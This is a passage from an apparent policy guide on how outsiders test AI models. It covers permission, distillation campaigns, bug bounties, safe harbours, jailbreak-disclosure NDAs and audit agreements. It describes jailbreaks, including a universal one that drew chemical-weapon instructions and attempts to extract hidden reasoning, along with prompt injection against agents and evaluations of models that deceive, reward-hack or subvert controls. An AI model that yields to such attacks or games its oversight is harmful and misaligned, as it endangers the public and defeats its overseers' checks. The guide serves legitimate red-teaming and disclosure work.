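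However, the owner of a model represents its users badly when their interests conflict. Patients would want someone to discover that a medical model recommends a dangerous dose, but the company that owns it may prefer that nobody did, especially if it is about to sell the model to a hospital. The company's refusal to allow testing is then weak evidence of what patients would accept.

A defender of consent can reply that the patients did not choose the tester either, and that a self-appointed tester is accountable to nobody if the test harms them. This objection is convincing when a test touches shared systems or other people's data, but much less so when someone types questions into their own account, because that poses little risk to others and the model's owner offers it for that purpose.

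### The public interest

Owners also choose their testers, and can leave out their critics. Longpre (2024) complained in *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation & Red Teaming* that companies gave explicit permission only through selective access programmes, and that researchers without connections to the leading laboratories feared losing their accounts. Blili-Hamelin, Anderson and colleagues argue in *ARVA Announces Support for Open Letter on Voluntary Safe Harbor Protections* that communities cannot find the flaws that affect them without oversight by outsiders such as journalists and civil society groups. Farid Johnson, of the Knight Institute at Columbia University, points out that companies cannot fix flaws that researchers are afraid to report. All of them were campaigning for safe harbours to make permission easier to get, but their reasons also support testing without permission when an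 owner refuses.

The ACM code goes further and allows unauthorised access "when compelled by the public good". But anyone can claim to serve the public, including a vandal or a competitor. In one of ACM's fictional case studies, a web host shelters criminals and ignores repeated requests to stop, in a country whose laws do not cover the problem. Security companies and government organisations build a worm that destroys the criminals' services. ACM judges the worm consistent with the code, but acknowledges that vigilantes might cite it as a precedent. It therefore considers such measures acceptable only after other approaches have failed.

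An AI tester should first look for a permitted route, such as a bounty programme or a similar open-weight model, and record why it was not enough. ACM expects people who break a rule to accept responsibility, which is difficult to do anonymously. USENIX warns researchers against choosing the decision they want and then finding an ethical argument for it, and suggests asking how somebody outside the project would judge the work. These precautions give other people something to check, though they do not prove that a tester's motives are good.

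### Harm and the use of the finding

A test can also be judged by what it could damage and what the tester did with the result, regardless of permission. By this standard, an account holder who tests without permission and reports a dangerous flaw behaves better than an authorised auditor who sells the same flaw to criminals. *The Menlo Report* supports part of this view, since it weighs risks to individuals against benefits to society, not benefits to the researcher.

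But a tester can wrong people without causing them any loss. Someone who reads a patient's messages, keeps no copy and tells nobody may do no damage, yet the patient had a right to keep them private. Researchers at the University of Minnesota submitted deliberately flawed code to the Linux kernel, the core of a widely used open-source operating system, without asking the people who maintain it. Even if none of the code reached users, the maintainers had good reason to object to being experimented on.

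Counting lost privacy and unwanted experiments as harms is sensible, but it brings back much of the concern for consent. Testers also don't know what a test will reveal when they decide whether to run it, so they have to be judged by the harm they could reasonably foresee. USENIX considers it unethical to foresee a harm, go ahead anyway, and then explain in the paper how others might avoid it.

### Conditions most people can accept

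People who disagree about permission can still agree on much of how a tester should behave. For example, testers should use their own accounts, under their real names. Using a borrowed or stolen API key makes another customer pay for the test and may get them banned. A false identity makes it harder for the model's owner to contact the tester if something goes wrong.

Testers should also avoid other people's data. To check whether a chatbot leaks messages between users, a tester can open two accounts if the owner allows it, or ask a colleague to open the second, then put an invented message in one and try to retrieve it from the other. The tester then doesn't need to read a real patient's messages, and should stop if any appear.

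Researchers should run the smallest test that shows the flaw. USENIX asks them to scale down experiments on live services and to consider other methods, even if they are more difficult, because each query uses the owner's computing time and may take up its staff's time. Even the smallest test can be large, since researchers need about 3,000 attempts to have a 95 per cent chance of seeing a flaw that appears once in a thousand independent attempts.

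Testers can take a salary or a bounty, but they should not profit from copying the model or demand money to keep quiet about its flaws. A tester who wants a copy has a reason to extract far more than the test needs, and one who is paid to keep quiet leaves users exposed to the flaws.

Finally, researchers should tell the owner about the flaw promptly. Because attackers may find a vulnerability independently, USENIX expects researchers to disclose it as soon as they discover it, unless they have strong reasons to wait. The conference may reject a paper if the researchers did not disclose the vulnerability before submitting. For 2026 it also required every submission to analyse who might be affected, according to *A Guide to Stakeholder Analysis for Cybersecurity Researchers* (2025).

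The safe harbour that Longpre proposed similarly requires researchers to test only in-scope models, avoid harming users or systems, protect privacy, and disclose flaws to the owner before publication.

An owner may still refuse permission when a tester meets all these conditions. People who think consent is essential would then rule out the test, while those who put the public interest first would allow it if the suspected flaw was serious and no permitted route would reveal it. The better answer probably depends on what the test could affect. If the prompts affect only the tester's own account, a refusal is a weak reason to leave people exposed to a serious flaw. But if the test could disturb shared systems, the tester should normally accept the refusal, because the owner may know of dangers the tester cannot see. In either case, testers who break the terms should say so and explain why,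 as USENIX asks its authors to do.

### Copying a model by distillation

In distillation, a developer trains one model on the outputs of another, usually stronger, model. It is a form of reverse engineering that reproduces what a model can do without necessarily revealing how it works. Companies routinely distil their own large models into cheaper ones, but distilling a competitor's model is disputed.

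Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) accused three Chinese developers, DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax, of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to conduct more than 16 million exchanges with Claude, over 13 million of them by MiniMax. When Anthropic released a new model during MiniMax's campaign, MiniMax allegedly redirected nearly half its traffic to it within 24 hours. DeepSeek allegedly asked Claude to write out the reasoning behind finished answers, which could then serve as training data. Anthropic said it had linked each campaign to a company through IP addresses, request metadata and signs in the infrastructure, and that in some cases industry partners had seen the same activity. None of the three companies had responded publicly when TechInformed reported the accusation.

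In September 2026, a joint advisory from the US agencies NSA, CISA and FBI accused the same three companies, along with Alibaba, StepFun and Z.AI, of making distillation the core of their development strategy. *OpenAI accuses top Chinese lab of distilling models* (Ruberry, 2026) reported that OpenAI made a separate accusation against Moonshot on 30 September. By October, Anthropic had attributed campaigns to seven Chinese laboratories, but *U.S. Agencies Accuse Six Chinese AI Firms of Model Distillation* (EconoTimes, 2026) cautioned that the disclosures did not measure how much China's AI sector overall relied on distillation.

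China's Ministry of Commerce called the agencies' allegations groundless. In *China dismisses US AI distillation claims, vows countermeasures*, an article in the state-run *Global Times*, Chen and Li (2026) report the ministry's view that distillation is a neutral technique that developers everywhere use, including American ones. The ministry had said in July that many US companies had distilled Chinese models. Chen and Li also complain that the agencies published no evidence.

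The ministry is right that the technique is neutral, and Anthropic and the US agencies also call it legitimate, but this does not rebut the accusation about false accounts. If the accusations are true, the companies broke nearly every condition above: they hid who they were, took millions of answers without trying to demonstrate a flaw, and used those answers to build competing products. American companies that did the same to Chinese models would deserve the same criticism.

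It is harder to judge a company that pays for ordinary accounts in its own name and distils a model openly. The public might gain cheaper models, and the original model's owner would know whom to sue. But the company would still be copying for profit, so the arguments for testing in the public interest would not apply. Anthropic also argues that distilled models are unlikely to keep the original's safeguards. This is plausible, but its account includes no tests of the resulting models.

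Distillation also causes problems for honest testers. Anthropic has tightened checks on accounts for security research programmes because distillers had exploited them. The US agencies recommend that companies subtly alter their answers to suspected distillers. If a company mistook a tester for a distiller, the tester would unknowingly measure behaviour that ordinary users never see.

### OpenAI's warnings about hidden reasoning

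In September 2024 OpenAI released o1-preview and o1-mini, models that work through a problem in text before they answer. Users saw only a filtered version of this reasoning, which a second model produced, and some tried to extract the original with jailbreaks. According to eDiscovery Today's *OpenAI Has Threatened to Ban Users* (2024), one user reported getting a warning email after using the phrase "reasoning trace", and others, including Riley Goodside, a prompt engineer at Scale AI, confirmed it. Futurism reported that the emails accused users of "attempting to circumvent safeguards" and warned that they might lose access to the model.

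One recipient of OpenAI's warning emails was Marco Figueroa of Mozilla, who had been testing the model with jailbreaks. "OpenAI, we are researching for good!" he wrote, in a post that 80 Level quoted. These accounts come from users' own posts, so they do not establish how many people OpenAI warned or exactly what triggered the emails.

When OpenAI announced the models, it gave reasons for hiding the text. It said it wanted to monitor reasoning that it had not trained to look acceptable, and did not want to show such reasoning directly to users. It also mentioned competitive advantage. That concern looks stronger given the later accusations against DeepSeek and Moonshot, which Anthropic says tried to obtain Claude's reasoning. An owner also cannot easily recognise a distiller from one account, because Anthropic's figures work out at fewer than 700 exchanges per account, while the four testers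 in the earlier example each sent a thousand prompts.

Even so, an individual who asked o1 about its reasoning from their own account met most of the conditions. They read nobody else's data and cost OpenAI little money. The question also had some public value, because users could not otherwise check whether the filtered version of the reasoning matched the original. Publishing a working extraction method without telling OpenAI would have been harder to defend.

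The reported warnings seem poorly matched to the risk. Anthropic identifies distillation by similar prompts repeated across many coordinated accounts, and notes that a single such prompt can look harmless. A warning triggered by two words would go to curious users as well as distillers. According to OpenAI's help page, people can appeal a warning they think was a mistake, but continued violations may lead to permanent deactivation.

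### The New York Times and its evidence

In December 2023, *The New York Times* sued OpenAI and Microsoft for copyright infringement, and its complaint included examples of ChatGPT reproducing its articles almost word for word. OpenAI replied in January that such copying was a "rare bug" and that the newspaper might have manipulated its prompts and picked the best results from many attempts (Fortune, 2024).

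The next month OpenAI went further and told the court that the Times had "paid someone to hack OpenAI's products". Its motion, quoted in ChatGPT Is Eating the World's *OpenAI moves to dismiss New York Times suit* (2024), alleged that getting the results had taken tens of thousands of attempts and deceptive prompts that exploited a bug. It did not accuse the newspaper of breaking any anti-hacking law, according to Insurance Journal's *OpenAI Says New York Times ‘Hacked’ ChatGPT to Build Copyright Lawsuit* (2024). The Times answered that it had simply used the product to look for copies of its own work. In a March court filing, it said that the first few words or sentences of an article were enough to draw out the text, according to Bloomberg Law's *New York Times Refutes OpenAI’s Claim of Hacking ChatGPT Prompts* (2024).

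Both descriptions could be accurate, because a simple prompt may succeed only rarely. One long, nearly verbatim passage is good evidence that a model has memorised an article, but it does not show that ordinary users often receive such passages. A tester who claims that they do has to report the failed attempts too.

The Times was looking for its own text, so its test did not depend on reading other users' conversations. It stood to gain from the lawsuit, but asking a court to compensate an alleged injury is different from copying a product or demanding money for silence. It is less clear that the Times gave prompt notice. OpenAI complained in its January statement that the newspaper had mentioned the problem during negotiations but refused to share examples. If so, the Times left the company less able to fix a flaw that also affected other publishers.

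Expecting the Times to ask permission would have been unrealistic, since OpenAI had an obvious interest in refusing to help a likely opponent gather evidence. Courts can order a company to produce evidence once a lawsuit has begun, but a publisher needs some evidence to decide whether to sue. Even a court order may not secure the evidence. In July 2026 the Times and other news organisations asked the judge to punish OpenAI for allegedly deleting ChatGPT conversation logs and concealing for two years that it had tools to search for their content, according to Law360's *OpenAI Accused Of Hiding Evidence In NYT Copyright Fight*.

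The US government has since backed OpenAI in the copyright dispute, ABC News reported in *Trump administration backs OpenAI in New York Times' copyright case* (2026). In early November 2026, the publishers were still waiting for a summary judgment ruling, a decision without a full trial, according to Rijo's *OpenAI quotes 20 briefs, US government included, against New York Times* (2026). The ruling may not address how the Times tested ChatGPT, because the main dispute is whether OpenAI's use of the publishers' articles was fair.

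## Getting permission through a public programme

Some published policies that authorise outside testing belong to bug bounties, and others to vulnerability disclosure programmes, which accept reports but pay nothing. Some bounties admit only people who have applied and signed an NDA.

### Reading the policy before testing

A programme may not permit everything its title suggests. In March 2026 OpenAI (2026) opened a public Safety Bug Bounty for risks that are not security vulnerabilities, but it excluded jailbreaks. The programme mainly covers agents, which are models that take actions for a user, such as browsing the web. For attacks in which planted text makes a user's agent leak the user's data, OpenAI accepts a report only if the attack works at least half the time.

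Dangerous medical advice is not on OpenAI's list either. The company may still reward an unlisted flaw if it leads directly to user harm and has a specific fix. It decides this case by case after the test, so a tester should ask beforehand.

The list does include outputs that reveal proprietary information about a model's reasoning. Eighteen months earlier, OpenAI had reportedly warned users who tried to see o1's reasoning. Jailbreaks remain out of scope, so a tester who plans to use one to extract the reasoning still needs to check with the company.

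A programme's scope also changes. In July 2026 OpenAI (2026) announced that its bounty for biological risks would drop GPT-5.5 after 27 July and cover only GPT-5.6. A researcher who started work in August using the April rules would have tested the wrong model. OpenAI promised to tell accepted researchers about later changes, so outsiders cannot rely on the announcement for the current scope.

The policy may then restrict methods. OpenAI requires anyone who tests the connections between its agents and outside tools to obey the terms of the companies that run those tools. Anthropic's disclosure policy permits only the actions "minimally required" to prove that a vulnerability exists, according to CyberScoop's *HackerOne rolls out industry framework to support ‘good faith’ AI research*. For example, a tester who has proved a leak by retrieving one invented message from a second account has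 no reason to retrieve more.

An owner can promise not to sue a tester, not to ban the tester's account, or both. An owner that has promised only not to sue can still close the account. Permission to test doesn't include permission to publish. Anthropic's policy supports researchers' right to disclose what they find, but asks them to coordinate the timing with the company and to notify it before telling anyone else.

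A hosted model may run on a cloud company's computers and connect to other businesses' services, and the owner's promise does not bind any of those companies. GitHub, which hosts software projects, gives testers some help with this problem in its bug bounty. Before it shares the substance of a report with an affected third party, it notifies the tester and gets the third party to agree not to take legal action. It shares the tester's name only with written permission. These steps do not protect a tester whom the third party identifies from its own logs.

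### A legal and a technical safe harbour

*A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (Longpre, Kapoor and colleagues, 2024) asked AI companies to make both promises. (Red teaming means testing a system by attacking it as an adversary would.) Under the legal safe harbour, a company would treat good-faith research as authorised under the CFAA, make no claim under the DMCA and waive any of its terms that forbade the work. Under the technical safe harbour, it would make all reasonable efforts not to penalise researchers' accounts, and would reinstate any it suspended by mistake.

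The technical promise is harder to keep because a researcher and an attacker may send identical prompts. Longpre and colleagues suggested two ways to tell them apart. A university or non-profit organisation could vet researchers in advance, give them access through its own API keys and take responsibility for any misuse. The University of Michigan already did something similar for researchers who wanted Meta's social media data. Alternatively, the owner could suspend suspicious accounts as usual and let researchers appeal to an independent reviewer. The first method would let researchers work without interruption, but Longpre and colleagues acknowledge that an owner could choose only a few partners and leave out its critics.

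Protection would depend on what the researcher did, not who they were. Anyone who broke the law or the disclosure rules would lose it, so the proposal should not help criminals. But somebody has to judge good faith, and at the time Meta and Anthropic reserved "sole discretion" to judge it themselves. Longpre and colleagues considered removing that power essential. A researcher who depends on the owner's discretion learns whether the work was authorised only after the owner has seen the results, which may embarrass the owner.

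The promises would also cover only civil claims by the owner. Generating some kinds of content, particularly images and video, can be a crime even if done to test a safeguard, and a company cannot waive criminal liability.

To show that existing policies deterred research, the team reviewed seven companies: OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, Inflection, Meta, Midjourney and Cohere. It found an appeals process for enforcement decisions only at OpenAI, Inflection and Midjourney. The team knew of public-interest researchers who had lost accounts at OpenAI, Anthropic, Inflection and Midjourney. To protect the other researchers' anonymity, it described only the case of Reid Southen, an artist and co-author of the paper. Southen had investigated what he called Midjourney's "visual plagiarism problem", and Midjourney repeatedly suspended his account without warning. Replacing suspended accounts can cost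 hundreds of dollars, and Midjourney also blocked payment cards and email addresses.

The paper reports that researchers responded to such risks by choosing milder tests, such as testing text instead of images, and by sharing findings only with close contacts. Much of their work focused on Meta's Llama 2, which they could download and test without an account. In his talk on the proposal, Longpre added that some people feared that testing a company's models would hurt their chances of getting a job there.

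The suspensions are good evidence that companies enforced their terms against researchers. The evidence of a wider deterrent effect is weaker, because it comes from informal conversations among people campaigning for a change. Those conversations left out anyone who had given up, so they may understate the problem. But researchers also had another reason to prefer Llama 2, since it gave them white-box access, and the paper describes OpenAI's enforcement as often lax.

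Before the proposal was published, OpenAI read a draft and responded by extending its safe harbour to research on model vulnerabilities and academic research on model safety, though the paper found the wording ambiguous. More than 350 researchers and advocates then signed an open letter supporting the proposal. In February 2025, Stanford HAI's *Safeguarding Third-Party AI Research*, a policy brief by several of the same authors, still found that no major developer offered comprehensive protection.

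### HackerOne's standard wording

In January 2026, HackerOne published its *AI Research Safe Harbor Statement*, a standard text that companies can add to the programmes they run on its platform.

In the opening clause, the company declares that good-faith AI research is authorised. This is the most valuable part of the text, because computer misuse law in both the United States and the United Kingdom requires authorisation. But the specific commitments apply only to research on systems the company owns or controls, and only if the tester reports it "while this program is active". The wording may therefore exclude someone who finds no flaw and so reports nothing, or someone whose report arrives after the programme has closed.

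The company then exempts the research, "on a limited basis", from any of its terms that might interfere with the work. This addresses the contract problem, which the Register of Copyrights identified as researchers' main obstacle. The company also promises not to sue or report testers, even if they bypassed technical measures that protect the system, which rules out its own claims under section 1201. If someone else sues, the company will say that the tester acted in good faith, as long as the tester asks and the company has the information.

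HackerOne's definition of good-faith AI research is broader than the Justice Department's definition. It covers investigating "a potential flaw, vulnerability, or unintended outcome", so it would include testing a chatbot that recommends dangerous doses or gives women worse advice. It also omits the word "solely" from the department's requirement that testers access the computer solely for research. Testers must still design their work to avoid harm and use the results primarily to make the system or its users safer. A newspaper that tests a chatbot to gather evidence for a copyright lawsuit would struggle to meet the requirement on how results are used.

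According to HackerOne, conduct that may fall outside the definition includes withholding findings until the company pays, damaging systems unnecessarily and taking sensitive data. Reverse engineering or duplicating a model to create a competing product may also fall outside it. A tester can therefore reverse engineer a model to understand it, but a company that distils the model to build a rival may not be protected.

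The last clauses state that third parties are not bound, and tell testers to ask before doing anything the policy doesn't clearly cover.

The statement makes no explicit promise about accounts. Exempting a tester from the terms removes the usual reason for a ban, but an automatic system may still suspend the account, and the statement provides no way to appeal. It also doesn't mention publication. In separate guidance, HackerOne tells companies not to decide alone whether a tester acted in good faith, and says both sides should turn to established best practice if they disagree. No independent body settles the matter if they still disagree.

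In its launch announcement, HackerOne (2026) lists Anthropic, General Motors and Goldman Sachs as customers, but it doesn't name any company that has adopted the AI safe harbour, there or in its guidance. A tester therefore has to look at the individual programme, where a badge marks adoption. HackerOne turns on its older safe harbour, which covers conventional security research, by default in new programmes, but companies have to choose the AI version. A safe-harbour badge may therefore refer only to the older one, so the tester should open the full text to check. Adopting the AI safe harbour doesn't change the programme's scope.

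### What 264 vendors publish

Most AI companies offer testers much less guidance. *Measuring the Vulnerability Disclosure Policies of AI Vendors* (Piao, Li and Woods, 2025) is another version of the study of 264 vendors discussed earlier. The researchers took their sample from nine lists of AI products by the market research firm Gartner. They searched for each company's disclosure policy on bounty platforms, on the web and in security.txt files, which websites use to tell people where to report vulnerabilities. They found 168 policies, 48 of which mentioned AI vulnerabilities.

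The team split the AI passages into 422 units and classified each by content. As a check, two researchers independently classified 100 of the units. Their Cohen's kappa was 0.816, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance.

They placed the vendors in three groups:

- **Proactive:** 46 vendors tell testers how they treat AI flaws. The paper gives this as 16 per cent, although 46 of 264 is closer to 17. Only nine of them actively encourage AI reports and explain what they want. Another 29 add AI products or flaws to an existing list, and eight direct AI reports to a separate address without offering a reward.
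- **Silent:** 115 vendors (44 per cent) accept reports but don't mention AI flaws.
- **Restrictive:** 103 vendors (39 per cent) either refuse AI reports or have no channel for any report.

The "restrictive" label suggests more hostility than the data supports, because only seven of the 103 vendors explicitly refused AI reports. For the other 96, the researchers found no channel. A policy that doesn't mention AI isn't always a refusal. Cursor, which makes an AI coding tool, had such a policy, yet it patched a prompt injection flaw that let attackers run their own code. Even so, a tester can't be sure that such a policy gives them permission.

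Of the policies that mentioned AI, 67 per cent included a safe harbour, compared with 18 per cent of the rest. This may be because companies with more experience of outside reports write fuller policies. Gartner's lists leave out many small firms that build products on other companies' models, and Piao and colleagues suspect that these firms have done even less.

The 27 per cent acceptance rate for jailbreaks is based on only eleven policies that took a position on them, three of which accepted reports. The vendors that excluded AI flaws usually argued that the behaviour was expected, had no demonstrable effect on security or could not be reproduced consistently. Google argued that a jailbreak affects only the user's own session and that a complete fix may be impossible. This is reasonable if the user obtains a rude joke, but much less convincing if the user obtains instructions for a weapon,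 which put people outside the session at risk.

The exclusions also cover many of the harms that people report. Piao and colleagues compared the policies with the AI Incident Database, a public collection of AI failures. Toxic content and false or misleading information made up 47 per cent of the incidents, but only a minority of vendors accepted reports of harmful output. The database relies heavily on news coverage, which probably inflates the share of failures that attract attention.

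### What the largest developers accept

Barton-Cooper and Gleave (2026) report in *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It* that Google DeepMind, Meta and SpaceXAI (formerly xAI) exclude jailbreaks from their disclosure programmes. Rich Barton-Cooper has found jailbreaks in several companies' models, and Adam Gleave runs FAR.AI, a non-profit that tests models for developers and governments. Google and Meta are among the most supportive vendors in Piao and colleagues' study, so a company can explain its AI policy clearly and still refuse jailbreak reports.

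Google prefers people to report bad answers inside its products, because it believes that fixing jailbreaks takes long-term work across several disciplines. When Barton-Cooper and Gleave tried this, they could mark an answer as unsafe but could not describe the method that produced it, and they received no acknowledgement. They also dispute Google's reasoning, because some defences can block a whole class of jailbreaks from a few examples. Both sides may be right, because a model's owner can quickly block a known technique without preventing new ones.

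SpaceXAI directs reports about its models to a safety email address. In October 2025 Barton-Cooper used it to report a universal jailbreak, one that works across a wide range of harmful requests. He included redacted evidence that the model had given instructions for building a chemical weapon, but received only an automated reply. The company may handle other reports differently.

OpenAI and Anthropic accept some jailbreak reports, mainly through private bounties for biological and other weapons risks. In OpenAI's bounty, testers look for a single prompt that makes the model answer five predetermined biology questions in a fresh chat without triggering moderation. In July 2026 OpenAI raised the reward from $25,000 to $50,000 and made the temporary bounty a continuing programme. Applicants submit their name, affiliation and experience, and those accepted must sign a non-disclosure agreement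 (NDA). The NDA for the *GPT-5.5 Bio Bounty Program*, which opened to applicants in April, covered "all prompts, completions, findings, and communications".

OpenAI's ordinary security bounty pays much more. Pogorelec (2026), in *OpenAI raises top bug bounty payout to $172,000 with bonuses*, reports that the company raised its maximum for exceptional critical findings in November 2026. The two payouts are for different work, so the gap doesn't show how OpenAI ranks the underlying risks, but it does give people who could do either kind of work a reason to choose conventional security.

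Anthropic's biological-risk bounty also requires participants to be accepted and to sign a non-disclosure agreement. Barton-Cooper and Gleave quote a rule that bars participants from disclosing jailbreaks, "even resolved ones", outside the programme without the company's express consent.

Anthropic treats cybersecurity jailbreaks very differently. The US government shut down access to its model Claude Fable 5 only days after release because of an alleged cybersecurity jailbreak. After restoring the model, Anthropic opened a programme on HackerOne for reports of such jailbreaks in it. Barton-Cooper and Gleave report that anyone can submit one without an NDA. Testers may publish once they have agreed the timing with Anthropic, and may report the same jailbreak to other affected companies. Anthropic does not pay for these reports.

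Anthropic also published a detailed account of what its filters should block, which helps testers recognise a real failure. The filters should block all requests to write ransomware or spread malware. They should also block penetration testing (authorised attacks on a client's systems) and the development of working exploits, because Anthropic cannot yet reliably tell professionals from criminals. They should allow debugging and secure coding. Getting Fable 5 to debug ordinary code therefore does not count as defeating the filters, even if they wrongly refused an earlier version of the prompt.

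Getting Claude to reveal its system prompt is out of scope for Anthropic's programme because, Anthropic says, it publishes such prompts itself and does not intend to prevent people from extracting them. That statement is not a safe harbour, but it would help an account holder if the company accused them of taking the prompt without authorisation.

### The dispute over non-disclosure agreements

Barton-Cooper and Gleave accept that a jailbreak can cause serious harm if it becomes public before the owner has fixed it, but they object that the NDAs continue indefinitely. An ordinary embargo would let researchers publish after a few months and warn other affected parties in the meantime, whereas the biological-risk bounties may require them to stay silent even after the owner has fixed the flaw.

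NDAs are a particular problem when a flaw transfers between models. A tester who submits a jailbreak to OpenAI's bounty and then finds that it also works on a Google model cannot be sure the NDA allows them to warn Google. Barton-Cooper and Gleave add that the agreements can prevent testers from informing governments. They also suspect that the secrecy protects the companies' reputations, since developers like to advertise that their models withstood outside testing.

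Some skilled testers may refuse to take part. Katie Moussouris, who created Microsoft's first bug bounty, asks why anyone would sign an NDA "for the privilege of telling an organization what's wrong with them". Barton-Cooper and Gleave also cite critical comments about the GPT-5.5 bounty on Hacker News, a technology forum. A few comments cannot show how many people stayed away, and people who object to a contract are more likely to post about it than people who sign it.

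The owners have a reasonable case for some secrecy. Anthropic's draft scale for grading jailbreaks treats a technique as less severe if a trusted reporter keeps it confidential, because attackers then have to discover it themselves. Secrecy can remain useful after a fix, since someone might adapt the old prompt to get past the new defence or try it on another company's model. Owners could also justify stricter rules for biology than for cybersecurity. If a jailbreak exposes a weakness in software, the maker can usually patch it, but there may be no similar remedy for a new pathogen.

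These arguments justify withholding the working prompt and the dangerous answers, but not permanently hiding that a jailbreak existed. The risk to other companies' models is a reason to let testers warn those companies. Barton-Cooper and Gleave propose an NDA that would keep full prompts and harmful outputs secret but let researchers describe their work in general terms once the flaw is fixed or a set period has passed. Researchers could also notify governments and the owners of other affected models at any time. In the longer run, Barton-Cooper and Gleave would like a neutral clearinghouse to handle the reports.

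Barton-Cooper and Gleave believe that Anthropic's cyber programme is more open because the government's intervention put the company under pressure, not because cyber jailbreaks are less dangerous. The timing is consistent with this, though Anthropic may have had other reasons. Either way, the programme shows that a large developer is willing to accept jailbreak reports without an NDA.

### Checklist before the first prompt

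- Save a dated copy of the policy, and check that it covers the exact model and product.
- Find the suspected flaw in the list of accepted flaws. If it isn't there, ask the owner and wait for a written answer.
- Note any limits on methods, accounts and the use of other people's data.
- Check whether the owner promises not to sue, not to suspend accounts, or both, and who decides whether a tester acted in good faith.
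- Find out when publication is allowed and whether the owner can refuse it indefinitely.
- Before signing an NDA, ask for written exceptions that allow warnings to governments and other affected owners.
- List every other company whose systems the test will reach, and either get its permission or leave those systems out.

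## Getting permission through an audit or partnership contract

An auditor can negotiate terms with a model's owner, while a bounty participant has to accept the owner's rules. An auditor can ask for things that public programmes rarely offer, such as unreleased models, internal test results and interviews with staff. In return, the owner usually asks for secrecy. METR, a non-profit that studies whether developers could lose control of their models, agreed to this in its first reviews of GPT-4 and Claude. According to *Clarifying METR's Auditing Role*, it worked under NDAs and had no right to disclose its findings to anyone outside the companies.

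Developers usually grant this kind of access through individually negotiated contracts that the public rarely sees (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, *Frontier AI Auditing*, 2026). Most of what outsiders know about the terms comes from announcements by testers and developers.

### Agreements in use

In February and March 2026 METR assessed the AI agents that Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI used internally, to judge whether the agents could start operating without human knowledge or permission. Under the terms described in METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), each company gave METR access to its most capable internal models, including their raw chains of thought (the unedited text in which a model works through a problem). The companies also shared non-public information about how they used and monitored AI. METR wrote a private report for each company, which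 then decided what non-public information METR could disclose. No company had the right to approve the public report that followed. The law firm Neal & Leroy (2026) advised METR on negotiating the agreements.

In September 2026 the heads of Anthropic and OpenAI both promised to give embedded evaluators, outside organisations that work inside an AI company, access similar to that of employees. More than 100 researchers and heads of organisations responded with an open letter, the AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026). They asked for evaluators to have the same access as highly privileged employees and to keep full editorial control. Some signatories run organisations that do this work and would benefit from better terms.

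*An update on independent evaluators* (Anthropic, 2026) reports that the company began giving a METR team employee-like access in October. According to Begeek's *Anthropic laisse des chercheurs regarder dans les coulisses de ses IA* (2026), the team has six researchers, who can publish their conclusions freely, with limited exceptions for sensitive information. Anthropic also uses SecureBio and the consultancy Accenture as evaluators.

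OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* followed on 16 November and named four assessors: Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce. Their jobs differ. In August 2025 the Frontier Model Forum, an association of leading AI developers, described three uses of outside assessors that help to show how. Assessors can confirm the owner's tests by repeating them, reviewing their design or checking whether the evidence supports the owner's conclusions. They can test how robust those conclusions are by applying their own methods. They can also supplement the owner's staff with expertise and extra capacity, which has less to do with checking claims.

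Transluce will mainly check OpenAI's internal tests. Its staff will spend six weeks reviewing whether they detect deception, manipulation and reward hacking, in which a model games its score instead of doing the task. Apollo Research and METR will do more of their own testing. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a team of six who will spend four months investigating whether models try to subvert the controls on them. METR will look for misbehaviour that OpenAI's tests may have missed in its largest reinforcement learning run, a stage of training in which a model learns from rewards.

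Goodfire's role is closer to supplementing OpenAI's own work. Its researchers will analyse the internal activity of OpenAI's models to monitor and debug training. They will publish some findings, but their main audience is OpenAI's own researchers. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Mowshowitz (2026) thought this looked a lot like contract work. The work may well make the models safer, but an outsider should not give it the same weight as an independent check on OpenAI's claims.

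Governments also test models by agreement. In August 2024 the US institute now called the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) announced that OpenAI and Anthropic would give it access to major new models before and after release. In a survey by the Future of Life Institute (2025), a non-profit that campaigns on AI risk, OpenAI reported working with the US and UK institutes and with private testers. OpenAI gave outside assessors of its o3 model early checkpoints (versions saved during training) and the version it planned to launch.

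The Frontier Model Forum mentions that government testers can use classified knowledge that a company lacks. The two institutes' countries belong to the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science (2026), which described third-party evaluators as crucial to trusted adoption of AI. But where no law requires the test, a government institute needs the owner's permission, much as METR does.

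### Scope

Suppose the owner of the medical chatbot hires an auditor to find out how often it recommends a dangerous dose. The owner will want a narrow question, because every extra system takes up staff time and exposes more secrets. But the auditor may find that the model gives safe answers alone and dangerous ones when a hospital connects it to a drug database. If the contract covers only "the model", the auditor cannot investigate the connected system. Brundage and colleagues warn against testing one component and drawing a conclusion about the whole system.

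A workable clause names the risk, the models and the connected products, and leaves the choice of methods to the auditor. METR's agreement with OpenAI comes close to this, since it covers one training run but lets METR set its own priorities within it. The clause also needs a way to extend the scope. Transluce can request more access at any point under the terms in its *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*, and OpenAI decides whether to grant it. Transluce will publish what it requested, what OpenAI declined and how this affected its conclusions.

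The same clause should protect the auditor legally by declaring the listed tests authorised and overriding any standard terms that ban reverse engineering. It should also specify who will get consent from the cloud company and the hospitals.

### Depth and length of access

Developers that sign the EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice agree to give outside evaluators "appropriate" access, but the code doesn't specify what that means in practice. *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) proposed three access levels and matched each to a phrase in the code.

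| Level | Access to the model | Information about it | When it might suit | Phrase in the EU code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AL1 | Black-box: inputs and outputs | Minimal, such as the system prompt and a list of safeguards | A minor update or a low-risk new model | "best practice" |
| AL2 | Grey-box: some internal values, and further training on the tester's data | Substantial, such as how the owner ran its own tests | A significant jump in capabilities | "the state of the art" |
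| AL3 | White-box: full access to internal activity, and control over how further training works | Comprehensive, such as complete internal test reports | A step-change in capabilities, or a release that depends on the result | "more innovative" |

The researchers match "best practice" to the lowest level, although the phrase suggests a higher one. This is their own interpretation, so an owner could sign the code and still reject it.

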